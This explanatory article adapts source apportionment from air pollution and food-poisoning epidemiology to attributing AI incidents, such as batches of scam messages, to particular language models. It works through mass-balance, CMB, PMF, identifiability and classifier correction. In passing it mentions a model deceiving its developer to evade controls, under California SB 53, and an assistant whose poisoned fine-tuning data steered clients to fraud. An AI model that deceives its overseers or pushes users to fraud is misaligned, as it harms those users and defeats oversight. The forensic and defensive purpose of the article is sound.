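# Attributing AI incidents to specific models with source apportionment

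## What it means to attribute an AI incident to a model

Attributing an AI incident means working out which AI system, if any, caused a harmful event or series of events. Sometimes a company can settle the question by finding the whole exchange in its own logs. Often, though, investigators have little more than the systems' outputs, and several systems may have contributed. Source apportionment is a family of statistical methods for estimating what each source contributed to a mixture. Atmospheric scientists use it to work out how much of a city's air pollution comes from traffic, wood stoves or power stations, by measuring the air and comparing it with the typical chemistry of each source. The same reasoning might work for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

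Suppose an investigator at a consumer protection agency holds 400 scam messages. Several language models wrote them, but the investigator does not know which models, or in what proportions. There are three things to ask:

- Which model wrote this particular message?
- What share of the 400 messages did each model write?
- Which model, if any, caused the victims' losses?

These questions are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence, and an investigator may be able to answer one and not the others.

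### Messages, shares and losses

The 400 messages are a *mixture*, a collection of unlabeled items from several sources. A *source profile* is the typical pattern of measurable features in one source's output, such as sentence length, punctuation or frequent use of certain phrases. A model's *output fingerprint* is a source profile made up of regularities that nobody put there on purpose.

The simplest profile is a single phrase. Suppose only two models could have written the 400 messages, and that in tests Model A opens 30% of its scam messages with "I hope you are well" while Model B opens 10% that way. If 80 of the 400 messages have this opening, each model probably wrote about half, because 200 messages from Model A would include 60 such openings and 200 from Model B would include 20. The mass-balance equation used in air-pollution research generalizes this calculation. Chance could easily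 move the estimate by ten percentage points either way, but it is still usable. The authorship of any one message is much less certain. An investigator who attributes all 80 of those messages to Model A will misattribute about 20 of them, and guessing who wrote the other 320 from the phrase's absence is barely more accurate than a coin toss.

Real methods weigh many features together, usually with a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new texts. Here the examples are texts from models that the researchers ran themselves. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) trained a classifier that picked the right model out of six with 98% accuracy from a few turns of conversation. A scam message of one or two lines gives a classifier much less text to work with.

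The difference between judging one item and judging a batch also matters to people who buy access to models. A company that sells a named model through an API, the connection over which software sends requests and receives text, can secretly answer some of those requests with a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that no single response can reveal this, and introduces a test that counts how many responses in a batch look atypical for the advertised model. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test detected it with a probability of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on all 26 honest services. A detection like this shows that a batch is mixed, but to estimate each model's share, an investigator also needs a profile of every model in the mix.

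Attributing losses to a model is a separate question from attributing messages to it. Even if Model B wrote to all nine people who sent money, they may have paid only after a phone call from a person, or the scammers may have been ready to send much the same words without any model. Forensic scientists already separate such claims. The University of Dundee's *Hierarchy of propositions* divides claims into levels, including the offence, the activity and the source of a trace, and notes that the value of a finding depends heavily on the level. Glass on a defendant's clothes may have come from a smashed window, but the university's *Source level propositions* explains that such a claim does not address how or why the glass got there. "Model A wrote this message" is also a claim about source.

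### What counts as an incident

An *incident* here means an event, or a pattern of events, in which someone misused a deployed or running AI system, or the system failed, and harm followed or nearly followed. Official definitions differ on whether near harm counts. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls potential harm a "hazard". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several other definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes near harms. The European Union's AI Act mostly limits "serious incident" to events in which harm has already occurred, whereas California's SB 53 also covers some events that come before any harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls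 in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The broad definition makes more sense for attribution, because tracing a message that a spam filter stopped takes the same methods as tracing one that cost somebody their savings.

Attribution also depends on what is counted, so a model's share means little until the investigator states the unit. Sidhu and colleagues list as open questions whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or deployments. Suppose Model A wrote 200 opening lines that nearly everyone ignored, and Model B wrote the exchanges that ended in payment. Model A's share is half if the unit is the message, and close to nothing if the unit is money lost.

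### The levels of a source

A *source* is whatever the investigator wants to trace the evidence to. "Which model?" can be a request for any of the following.

| Level | What it names | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The organisation that runs a model and offers access to it, which need not be the one that trained it | Microsoft, when it offers OpenAI's models through its Azure service |
| Family | A line of related models | Alibaba's Qwen |
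| Version | One release within a family | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 |
| Fine-tune | A model that someone made by training an existing model further on new data | A Qwen model after extra training on sales scripts |
| Configuration | A model together with the software and instructions around it | A scam bot with hidden instructions and access to a messaging account |

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A *fine-tune* starts from finished weights and adjusts them with further examples, so it usually keeps many of the original model's behaviours and gains new ones. A configuration also includes everything else that shapes the output, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer supplies with every conversation) and the scaffolding (code that passes text between the model, the user and any tools). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell,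 Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an incident caused by a configuration change. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Identifying the model version alone would not have explained the incident.

An incident may have an answer at one level but not at another. If the scammers downloaded a model with public weights and ran it on their own computer, the messages come from a model family but have no provider, so there is no company to contact. Models from one publisher can also belong to different families. Cisco, the networking company, studied the Nemotron models that NVIDIA publishes. Some of them started from Qwen weights, others from Meta's Llama or from NVIDIA's own, so the name "Nemotron" identifies the publisher but not the family. Cisco argues that evidence about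 who operates a service cannot replace evidence about what a model descends from, or the reverse. There may also be no record of a model's descent. Hugging Face, a public repository, hosts more than two million models, and Cisco reports that organisations that download and fine-tune them often keep no clear record of their changes.

In other cases a correct answer exists, but the available evidence is not enough to determine it. Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, tested 182 model variants from six families to see whether an outsider could tell that a service was running a descendant of a known model. Their method needs the service to return, with each word fragment, the probability that the model gave it. The method separated descendants from other models of the same family with scores of 0.85 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but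 it could not identify which descendant was running. White and colleagues found a similar limit in identifying system prompts. Their classifiers could tell two prompts apart with about 91% accuracy on average, but with more candidates they struggled to get past 63% using a language model they had fine-tuned for the task.

A model's version name does not identify a fixed configuration, even when the name includes a date. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same request, with the same settings, to six OpenAI model names over two months. They recorded the code that OpenAI returned to identify the system behind each response. Across 69,600 observations, no name kept a single code. OpenAI returned 37 different codes for the most stable name, a dated version from May 2024, and 223 for the undated gpt-4.1. Changes to hardware and serving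 software can alter the code, as can changes to the weights, so these counts do not establish that the models' responses changed. The uncertainty about versions has consequences for regulators. When reports emerged in late December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, the provider was obvious, but according to Ristea and Mavroudis it remains unclear which version produced them.

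### Three kinds of evidence and who can see them

*Outputs* are the messages, images, code or actions themselves. The people who receive them and the platforms that carry them can see them and share them with others. An investigator can compare outputs with source profiles or look for a *watermark*, a statistical signal deliberately placed in the outputs that someone with the key can detect.

*Traces around the outputs* are evidence that a system or its user leaves behind while producing or using the outputs. A coding tool may sign the changes it makes to a program. A seized server may hold the credentials its owner used to reach a model, a mail host's log may contain a network address, and an image file may carry metadata that names the tool that made it. Platforms, hosting companies and the victim's technical staff normally hold this material, while someone with only a screenshot of a text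 message has almost none of it. A trace that only one source produces is a *tracer*, and a single tracer can be stronger evidence than any amount of stylistic comparison if nobody forged it.

*Provider records* include accounts, prompts, responses, payment details and logs of which model version produced each response. Normally only the provider can see them, and everyone else has to ask or go to court. A business that builds its own service on another company's model has logs of its own prompts and tool use but cannot see the weights.

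*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives an invented example in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider, who holds the weights and training data, can link the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning data with high confidence. The firm, using its logs, reaches medium confidence. An outside regulator sees only the outputs and cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in its inputs, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model. These confidence levels are Dehghantanha and Homayoun's judgement, not measurements, but in real incidents too, the party furthest from the harm often holds the evidence that best explains what happened.

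Developers' published policies offer limited help. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly mention downstream attribution, though companies may do more than they publish.

Even a fully cooperative provider could not supply the shares for the 400 messages, because it can count only what passed through its own systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly catching people who appeared to use several AI models, and its 2026 report of the same name describes people who may switch models at different points in their work. Provider records do not establish the losses either. OpenAI banned a Cambodia-based scam network's accounts after a lead from WhatsApp, but could not verify what victims had lost, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*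 (2026). To calculate the shares, the investigator would need matching records from every provider, and no provider has records for a model run on a scammer's own computer. The alternative is to estimate the shares from the outputs.

### The argument in six premises

The case for using source apportionment in this way runs as follows.

1. The sources are listed. Every model that wrote any of the messages is among the candidates.
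2. Their profiles differ, at the level of source that the investigator wants to name.
3. The profiles hold steady. A model wrote for the scammers much as it writes when the investigator tests it.
4. Nothing alters the outputs on the way. Nobody has translated, paraphrased or edited the messages enough to disturb the profiles.
5. The sample is fair. One model's messages were as likely to reach the investigator as another's.
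6. Producing an output amounts to causing the harm.

If all six premises hold, a model's share of the messages is also its share of the responsibility for the incident. Premises 1 to 4 alone are enough to estimate each model's share of the 400 messages, or the probability that a given model wrote a particular one. Any claim about the whole scam campaign also requires premise 5, since a platform's filters may have stopped most of one model's messages and few of another's. Better classifiers would not make premise 6 more plausible, because it is not a statistical assumption. One model could have written all 400 messages without affecting whether people paid.

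## How source apportionment works in air pollution and food poisoning

Atmospheric scientists began tracing the particles in city air to their sources in the late 1960s, and epidemiologists have since done the same with the bacteria that cause food poisoning. Both groups could measure a mixture but had no record of how it had formed. The investigator with the 400 scam messages is in the same position.

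### The mass-balance equation

Hopke and Cohen (2011), in *Application of receptor modeling methods*, explain the reasoning with the lead in a sample of air. The total is the lead from vehicles, plus the lead from incinerators, plus the lead from smelters, and so on. Each of these amounts is a product of two numbers: how much material from that source is in the air, and what fraction of the material is lead. The same is true of every other chemical in the sample, which gives the *mass-balance equation*:

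xⱼ = g₁f₁ⱼ + g₂f₂ⱼ + … + gₚfₚⱼ + eⱼ

Here xⱼ is the measured concentration of chemical *j*, and *p* is the number of sources. The scientist wants to know gₖ, the contribution of source *k*. The term fₖⱼ is the fraction of that source's material that is chemical *j*, and a source's fractions together make up its source profile. The last term, eⱼ, is the part of xⱼ that the sources don't explain.

Take a filter with two kinds of dust on it. Each microgram of traffic dust contains 0.40 micrograms of carbon and 0.05 of silicon, while each microgram of soil dust contains 0.05 of carbon and 0.30 of silicon. The filter holds 4.25 micrograms of carbon and 2.0 of silicon. If T is the amount of traffic dust and S the amount of soil dust, then:

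- Carbon: 0.40T + 0.05S = 4.25
- Silicon: 0.05T + 0.30S = 2.0

Multiplying the carbon equation by six and subtracting the silicon equation gives 2.35T = 23.5, so 10 micrograms came from traffic and 5 from soil. Traffic supplied two-thirds of the dust but 94% of the carbon, so a source's share of air pollution also depends on what the scientist counts.

The earlier calculation with "I hope you are well" has the same form, with the number of messages in place of the amount of dust and the frequency of the phrase in place of the fraction of carbon.

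### Chemical mass balance

The scientists who first used the equation, in the early 1970s, relied on tracers, according to Watson (2004), in *Protocol for Applying and Validating the CMB Model for PM2.5 and VOC*, guidance written for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A true tracer comes from only one source, so dividing the amount of tracer in the air by the tracer's fraction of that source's emissions gives the source's contribution. If other sources also emit the tracer, the result is too high. Treating silicon as a tracer for soil in the example above would give 2.0 ÷ 0.30, or 6.7 micrograms of soil dust, which is a third too much.

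Tracers can also stop working. *Review of Source Apportionment Techniques for Airborne Particulate Matter* (Kleeman, 2003) describes how lead was a tracer for exhaust from leaded petrol until most countries stopped using that fuel. The little lead still in the air then came from several smaller sources. Scientists sometimes used potassium as a tracer for burning wood, but charbroiled meat releases it too. A phrase peculiar to one language model could similarly stop being a reliable tracer if a competitor's next version also produced it.

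In 1973 the chemist Sheldon Friedlander introduced a solution that needs no tracers. It uses many chemicals at once, usually more chemicals than sources. Because every measurement contains some error, no set of contributions will then satisfy all the equations exactly, and the scientist looks for the set that comes closest. This is the *chemical mass balance* method, or CMB. It takes the source profiles as known and finds the contributions that minimise

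Σⱼ (xⱼ − Σₖ gₖfₖⱼ)² / σⱼ²

where σⱼ is the uncertainty in the measurement of chemical *j*. Dividing by σⱼ² gives precise measurements more influence than rough ones, which is why statisticians call the method *weighted least squares*.

Friedlander's version took no account of errors in the source profiles, although Watson notes that these are typically much larger than the errors in the air measurements. In 1979 Watson and another researcher, Dunker, independently proposed a correction called *effective variance*. It replaces σⱼ² with

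σⱼ² + Σₖ gₖ²σ²(fₖⱼ)

where σ(fₖⱼ) is the uncertainty in the profile. Suppose that a chemist measured the 4.25 micrograms of carbon to within 0.1, but that the carbon fraction of traffic dust is uncertain by 0.08 around its average of 0.40. Ten micrograms of traffic dust then bring an uncertainty of 0.8 micrograms of carbon, eight times the measurement error. Without the correction, carbon would have about 65 times as much weight in the calculation as it deserves. The corrected weights depend on the contributions, which are the unknowns, so the software starts from a guess, solves the equations, recalculates the weights and repeats until the answer settles.

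An investigator comparing language models would need the same correction, because a phrase's frequency in a few hundred test messages only estimates how often the model uses it.

The number of sources CMB can separate depends on which chemicals are measured. Kleeman cites a review of 22 studies in seven countries, in which those that measured only metals, ions and simple carbon could resolve three to six sources with reasonable certainty, and those that added detailed organic compounds could resolve eight or nine. According to EPA's *Air Pollutant Receptor Modeling*, CMB identifies types of source, such as vehicle exhaust, but cannot pick out individual emitters or separate sources with similar chemistry. The results have still been useful. Watson reports that an early version of CMB, used in Portland, Oregon, was the first to identify and measure home wood burning as a major cause of particle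 pollution in an American city.

### Positive matrix factorization

CMB is of little use where nobody has measured the local sources. *Positive matrix factorization*, or PMF, estimates the profiles and the contributions together from many samples of the same air. In *A Guide to Positive Matrix Factorization*, Hopke gives the example of a site near a steel mill and a highway when cars still burned leaded petrol. Car exhaust contained both lead and bromine, so the two rose and fell together from sample to sample, while chromium from the mill varied independently. A scientist could infer from this pattern that there were two sources, and work out the ratio of lead to bromine in the exhaust, without sampling the exhaust directly.

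PMF searches for the profiles and contributions that minimise

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ (eᵢⱼ / sᵢⱼ)²

where eᵢⱼ is the part of chemical *j* in sample *i* that the solution fails to explain, and sᵢⱼ is the uncertainty of that measurement. It allows no negative numbers in either the profiles or the contributions, since a source cannot emit less than nothing. The original program held the profiles fixed while it solved for the contributions, then held the contributions fixed while it solved for the profiles, and went on alternating until the numbers stopped changing.

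PMF works without measured profiles, but it needs far more data than methods that use them. Kleeman quotes a rule of thumb that an analysis of 50 chemicals requires at least 57 samples. The analyst also has to decide how many sources to look for, because the statistics do not determine the number. Even with negative numbers ruled out, there is usually more than one solution. The sources come out as unnamed *factors*, which the analyst has to identify by comparing them with profiles measured elsewhere.

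An investigator could group several months of scam messages by day and look for phrases and writing habits whose frequencies rise and fall together. This might show, for example, that the messages came from three sources. The investigator would still need reference outputs from known models to identify the model behind each source.

### What the methods assume

Watson's protocol lists six assumptions behind CMB. Most of them have a close match among the premises for attributing the scam messages.

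| Assumption for air pollution | Matching premise for AI outputs |
|---|---|
| Each source's composition stays constant while scientists sample the source and the air | 3: the profiles hold steady |
| The chemicals do not react with each other, so their amounts simply add up | 4: nothing alters the outputs on the way |
| Scientists have identified every source that could contribute significantly, and measured its profile | 1: the sources are listed |
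| The profiles are linearly independent, meaning that no profile is a weighted sum of others | 2: the profiles differ |
| There are no more sources than measured chemicals | 2: there are enough features to tell the profiles apart |
| Measurement errors are random, uncorrelated and normally distributed | 5, loosely: the sample is fair |

Linear independence requires more than that the profiles differ. If Model C's profile were exactly halfway between those of Models A and B, all three would differ, but a batch from Model C would look like an equal mixture of the other two.

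The match in the last row is loose because random errors are as likely to be too high as too low, while a spam filter that stops most of one model's messages always biases the estimate in the same direction. Collecting more messages will not correct that bias.

The protocol has no counterpart to premise 6, that producing an output amounts to causing the harm. CMB divides a mass of particles among their sources, but particles from different sources may not be equally dangerous. Mooibroek, Hoogerbrugge and Bloemen (2007), in *Implementation of source apportionment using Positive Matrix Factorization*, note that scientists did not yet know which sources of particles most harmed people's health.

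Watson acknowledges that real data never fully satisfy the assumptions, and summarises simulations of what happens when they fail. If a profile is wrong by the same proportion for every chemical, the estimated contribution is wrong in proportion. Random variation in the profiles causes less error. In a simulated city with four sources, the method estimated contributions to within about 30% even when the profiles varied by as much as 50%. Similarity between profiles caused larger errors. In a second simulated city, three of the ten sources had profiles that were nearly indistinguishable in the measured chemicals. Although the profiles varied by only 25%, the average errors for these three were 60% for soil, 50% for coal-fired power plants and 130% for background particles from elsewhere. Errors for the other seven sources stayed at around 30%.

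Whether two sources are too similar to tell apart can depend on what else is in the air. Watson cites a study by Lowenthal and colleagues, who could separate diesel from petrol exhaust when vehicles were the main source of carbon. When smoke from burning vegetation was also present, they could estimate only the total from all vehicles. Likewise, an investigator who can distinguish two versions of a language model in a test of those two alone might be able to identify only their family when a third model is in the mixture.

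Chemical reactions are harder to deal with. Sulphate particles form in the air from gases, and when they reach a filter they no longer carry the profile of the power station or ship that released the gas. According to Hopke and Cohen, neither CMB nor PMF can identify where such particles came from, so analysts usually list "sulphate" as if it were a source, which at least avoids guessing at the origin. For scam messages, the equivalent would be to report a share for "heavily edited text" rather than divide that text among the models.

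### Tests on air data

Comparison exercises test these methods by giving many teams the same data. *A New Methodology to Assess the Performance and Uncertainty of Source Apportionment* (Belis, Karagulian and colleagues, 2015) reports on two of them. In the first, 16 organisations analysed 180 samples from St Louis without knowing which city they came from. In the second, 21 organisations analysed artificial data that the organisers built from eight sources with known contributions.

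The teams submitted 344 estimates of a source's contribution, and 87% of them (89% for the artificial data alone) met the organisers' target of a 50% standard uncertainty. The target was generous because, by the usual convention for such scores, a result passes if it lies within two standard uncertainties of the reference value, so an estimate of nearly double the right answer could pass. The teams had the most trouble with small sources. Salt made up only about 1% of the particle mass in the artificial data, and most teams overestimated it. The stated margins of error were less reliable than the estimates, and 19% were probably too narrow.

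Belis and colleagues suggest that CMB and PMF agreed so well partly because the data largely met the methods' assumptions. The profiles were fairly stable, and little had altered the particles in transit. The exercises are therefore good evidence that the methods work when their assumptions hold, but weaker evidence of how they perform otherwise. In a later European exercise, *Evaluation of receptor and chemical transport models for PM 10 source apportionment*, 91% of the scores for the dataset as a whole were acceptable, but only 72% of those for how each source's contribution changed over time.

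Mooibroek and colleagues, at the Dutch public health institute RIVM, showed that a good fit can be misleading. They applied PMF to a year of simulated air data from Palookaville, an imaginary town the EPA invented for the purpose, and learned the true source contributions only afterwards. Their solution reproduced the total particle mass almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.993 between predicted and measured values, but its estimates for some individual sources were much less accurate.

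| Source | PMF estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic and roads | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| Area sources and dust | 20.7 | 28.1 |
| Residual oil combustion | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Lime kiln | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Asphalt roofing | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The estimate for the lime kiln was four times too high. The EPA had built the data from 16 source profiles, but the RIVM team used only ten factors to account for all the mass, so some of the material from the big sources was assigned to small ones. Hopke had analysed the same data independently and put the kiln at 5, an even larger overestimate. A similar error shared by several teams could have gone unnoticed in the St Louis exercise, because nobody knew the true contributions there and the organisers scored each team against an average of the teams' own results.

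Watson and Chow (2014), in *The Role of Receptor Models in Creating a Weight-of-Evidence Emission Reduction Strategy*, complain that free software and easily available data have led to the publication of many spurious results, and that few users follow the recommended checks. One check is to compare the results with a different kind of evidence. The RIVM team used wind directions, and found that the factor they had labelled as the airport lay south of the town's monitoring station, although the map showed the airport to the north. The map was wrong because the EPA had misplaced the airport when it created the data.

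### Tracing infections to animals

Epidemiologists who study food poisoning want to know how many people caught an infection from eggs, pork, chicken or some other source. Patients can rarely say which meal infected them, but laboratories can distinguish the many subtypes of *Salmonella* and similar bacteria. Some subtypes are more common in pigs and others in hens, so the mix of subtypes in each animal serves as its source profile.

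The simplest method divides the cases of each subtype among the sources in proportion to how common that subtype is in each one. *Molecular source attribution* (2022) gives an example in which a subtype has a frequency of 0.8 in one source, 0.5 in another and 0.1 in a third. If 14 people fell ill with that subtype, the method would assign eight cases to the first source, five to the second and one to the third.

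Danish scientists improved on this by using some subtypes as tracers. As *Salmonella Control Programs in Denmark* explains, they looked for subtypes found almost exclusively in one kind of animal or food and assigned all human cases of those subtypes to it. If these tracers suggested that eggs caused many infections and beef few, the scientists assigned most cases of a subtype found in both to eggs.

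Hald and colleagues turned the idea into a statistical model. *Critical Orientation in the Jungle of Currently Available Methods* (2019) gives its central equation:

λᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ × Mⱼ × qᵢ × aⱼ

The expected number of people who catch subtype *i* from source *j*, λᵢⱼ, depends on how common the subtype is in that source (pᵢⱼ), how much food from that source people eat (Mⱼ), how readily the subtype makes people ill (qᵢ), and how readily the food passes bacteria on (aⱼ). Adding up λᵢⱼ over all sources gives the expected number of cases of the subtype. In the model, the observed number varies around this total by chance.

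Suppose a subtype is equally common in eggs and pork, people eat twice as much pork, and eggs are five times as likely to pass the bacteria on, perhaps because people often eat them undercooked. Eggs would then cause five cases for every two from pork. Out of 70 patients, the model would assign 50 to eggs and 20 to pork, whereas the simplest method would assign 35 to each.

Unlike the air-pollution methods, this one starts from people who were harmed, and it allows equal amounts of contamination to do unequal damage. It therefore comes closer to answering what caused the scam victims' losses. For the scam messages, aⱼ would represent how readily one model's messages get people to pay. But it would also reflect every other difference between the sources. If the scammers used Model B only for people who had already shown interest, Model B would receive a high value for reasons unrelated to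 its writing.

The extra terms also make the model harder to solve. With 30 subtypes and five sources, there are 35 unknown values of *q* and *a* but only 30 counts of human cases, so scientists have to make further assumptions. *Source attribution of human campylobacteriosis at the point of exposure* used a version of the model for another gut bacterium, *Campylobacter*. It fixed *q* for subtypes that occurred in only one source and assumed a plausible range for the rest.

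This method depends on knowing what the animals carry. *Attributing Illness to Food* describes the Danish system, in which laboratories regularly tested every flock of laying hens, broilers, turkeys and ducks, along with pigs, dairy herds and meat on sale. A single body collected the results and compared them with samples from patients. The equivalent for language models would be a laboratory that regularly gathered outputs from every model scammers might use, including fine-tunes, and compared them with messages that victims reported.

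### Testing an attribution by intervention

The most persuasive check on an attribution is to act on the supposed source and see whether the harm declines. New Zealand did this with poultry and campylobacteriosis, the stomach illness that *Campylobacter* causes. Reported cases peaked in 2006 at more than 380 per 100,000 people (Sears, Baker and colleagues, 2011, *Marked Campylobacteriosis Decline after Interventions Aimed at Poultry, New Zealand*). Over the next two years, poultry companies tightened hygiene on farms and changed how they slaughtered and processed birds, and regulators limited the contamination allowed in fresh chicken. *Update on the campylobacter epidemic from chicken meat in New Zealand* (Baker, Grout and Wilson, 2020) reports that the rate in 2008 was half that of the previous five years.

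*Operationalising Factors That Explain the Emergence of Infectious Diseases* reports that cases attributed to poultry fell by 74%, and that more of the remaining cases were rural and linked to ruminants such as cattle and sheep. This is consistent with the fall of about half in total cases if poultry had caused about two-thirds of cases beforehand and the other sources hardly changed, since 74% of two-thirds is about half. The 74% figure itself comes from an attribution method, so the independent evidence that the method works is the fall in total cases, which doctors report whatever the source.

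Something other than the poultry measures might have changed in New Zealand at the same time, and several of those measures took effect together. Iceland's experience is more convincing because the rate of infection rose as well as fell, and coincidence is less likely to explain both changes. Until 1996, Icelandic shops sold only frozen poultry, which carries fewer live *Campylobacter*, and the country recorded about 10 cases per 100,000 people a year. It then allowed the sale of fresh poultry, and by 1999 the rate had reached 120. The rate fell almost to its original level when producers began testing flocks before slaughter and freezing the birds from infected ones, alongside other measures on farms.

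An intervention like this can separate explanations that fit the original data equally well. If the attribution method had confused chickens with cattle, controls on chickens would have made little difference. In Palookaville, shutting down the lime kiln would have removed 0.8 micrograms per cubic metre from the air instead of the predicted 3.3, exposing an error that was not visible from the correlation of 0.993. The intervention also tests cause directly by showing what happens to people when the source is reduced.

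It is a weaker test of the exact shares. If poultry caused two-thirds of New Zealand's cases and those cases then fell by three-quarters, poultry's share afterwards should have been about a third. Yet *Longitudinal survey investigating vectors and reservoirs for Campylobacter colonization of chickens* (2025) cites an estimate that poultry is the source of 84% of cases. The studies may have covered different areas or used different methods, but the two figures can hardly both be right for the same population. Baker and colleagues also saw no further decline in the decade after 2008, while the 2025 survey describes a gradual one.

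A source's share of pollution can also differ from the effect of removing it. Kleeman distinguishes measuring a source's contribution from predicting what would change if it emitted less. The two are much the same for soot, but sulphate and nitrate particles form from gases through reactions whose output is not always proportional to the amount of gas, so halving a power station's gas emissions may not halve the particles.

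With language models the gap could be wider still, because people can switch to another model. A provider that bans a scam network's accounts carries out a kind of intervention, and an investigator could check whether victims' losses fall afterwards. That would require reliable figures for losses before and after the ban, which OpenAI did not have when it banned the Cambodian network. If the scammers moved to another model within a day, losses might not fall at all, even if the banned model had written every message until then.

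## When only one set of shares fits the data

The Palookaville estimates fitted the data almost perfectly but were still wrong about the lime kiln. This can happen because different sets of contributions can add up to the same measurements. Estimates of each model's share of scam messages have the same problem.

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data would fix it at one value. Precision describes how much an estimate would vary from one batch of messages to the next. Collecting more messages improves precision but cannot make a quantity identifiable. If Models A and B both open 20% of their messages with "I hope you are well", counting that phrase gives no information about their shares, even with 400 million messages.

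### Shares from known profiles

Suppose the investigator has tested every model that could have written the messages. The mass-balance equation then becomes

Q(x) = s₁P₁(x) + s₂P₂(x) + … + sₙPₙ(x)

Here Pₖ(x) is the probability that a message from model *k* has the features *x*, sₖ is that model's share of the messages, and Q(x) is how often those features occur in the whole batch. The shares add up to one. In *Identifiability of Mixtures*, Tallis and Chesson (1982) call such a mixture identifiable if only one set of shares produces Q.

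Teicher (1963), in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures*, proved that only one set of shares fits any finite mixture of bell curves. Yakowitz and Spragins then found the general rule that the shares are unique if and only if the profiles are linearly independent. Yakowitz (1969) restates this rule in *A Consistent Estimator for the Identification of Finite Mixtures*.

In the earlier example, Model C's profile is halfway between those of A and B. An investigator can therefore take ten percentage points from A and ten from B, give all twenty to C, and predict exactly the same messages. Shares of 50%, 50% and 0% thus fit the data as well as 40%, 40% and 20%. Conversely, if two different sets of shares fit the same data, subtracting one equation from the other leaves a weighted sum of profiles that equals zero, and rearranging it expresses one profile as a weighted sum of the others.

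Even ordinary profiles can be dependent in this way. Yakowitz lists uniform distributions, in which every value in a range is equally likely, as a family whose mixtures are not identifiable. If one model's messages were evenly spread from 1 to 50 words, another's from 51 to 100 and a third's from 1 to 100, an investigator could not use message length to tell the third model from an equal mixture of the first two.

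In an extreme case, two companies serve the same model with the same settings and software. Their profiles are identical, so moving messages from one company to the other does not change the prediction. The investigator may be able to identify the model's total share, but can divide it between the companies only by using traces around the outputs or the companies' records.

The number of possible observations also limits how many sources the data can separate. Tallis and Chesson show that if each message can fall into only *n* categories, the limit is *n* sources. A single phrase gives two categories, present and absent, so it can separate at most two models. If A uses the phrase in 30% of messages, B in 10% and C in 15%, the phrase can't distinguish C from a mix of one-quarter A and three-quarters B. Ten phrases give 1,024 combinations, enough in principle for a long list of models, but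 400 messages are far too few to measure how often each combination occurs. A classifier avoids this problem by reducing all the features of a message to one label.

### Correcting a classifier's count

Suppose a classifier labels each of the 400 messages "A" or "B". The investigator has tried it on messages that Models A and B wrote in tests and recorded the results in a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to each model's outputs.

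| Label | Messages from Model A | Messages from Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | 80% | 30% |
| "B" | 20% | 70% |

The classifier labels 180 of the 400 messages "A", or 45%. This is not Model A's share, because some of those labels are mistakes. If *s* is A's true share, then

0.80s + 0.30(1 − s) = 0.45

so 0.50s = 0.15, and *s* is 30%. Model A wrote 120 messages, of which the classifier recognised 96. Model B wrote the other 280, and the classifier mistook 84 of them for A's. Together these make up the 180.

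Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give a version for any number of sources. They write the label frequencies as the confusion matrix multiplied by the shares, and find the shares by inverting the matrix. Their example is a program that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. The disease becomes more common in winter, but an infected lung looks much the same in any season, so doctors can work out the new rate from the program's predictions even though some are wrong. Epidemiologists had used a similar estimator as early as 1966.

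The matrix has to be invertible, which for two models means that the classifier labels their messages "A" at different rates. The classifier can meet this condition even if it is inaccurate or biased. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) points out that invertibility is the identifiability condition for this method. An investigator can check it in advance with test messages, which is not true of most of the premises behind the scam attribution. The method also needs the tests to include every model in the mixture (premise 1) and each model's messages to look as they did in the tests (premises 3 and 4).

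A classifier can still lose information contained in the messages. Tallis and Chesson prove that whenever the full profiles are linearly independent, there is a way to sort messages into a finite number of categories that keeps the shares identifiable. A particular classifier may not sort them that way, so a matrix that cannot be inverted may be a reason to build a better classifier.

Individual messages are still hard to attribute. Only 96 of the 180 messages labeled "A" came from Model A, so the probability that Model A wrote any one of them is 53%. For the 220 messages labeled "B", the probability that Model B wrote any one of them is 89%.

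### When two models are nearly twins

In a batch of 400, the 45% figure has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. To get the standard error of the share, the investigator divides this by the difference between the classifier's two rates, 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, which doubles it to 5 points. Model A's share is probably between 20% and 40%.

Now suppose A and B are successive versions of one model, and the classifier assigns the label "A" to 55% of A's messages and 45% of B's. These rates differ by only 10 percentage points, so the same sampling error of 2.5 points becomes an error of 25 points in the estimated share. If the estimate were 30%, a range of two standard errors would run from zero to 80%.

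| | Distinct models | Near-twins |
|---|---|---|
| Rates of the label "A" | 80% and 30% | 55% and 45% |
| Sampling error in the count | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Error in Model A's share | 5 points | 25 points |
| Messages needed for an error of 5 points | 400 | 10,000 |

The share is identifiable in both columns because unlimited data would determine it. Statisticians call the situation in the second column *near-collinearity*. It explains why three sources with almost indistinguishable profiles in Watson's simulated city had much larger errors than the rest.

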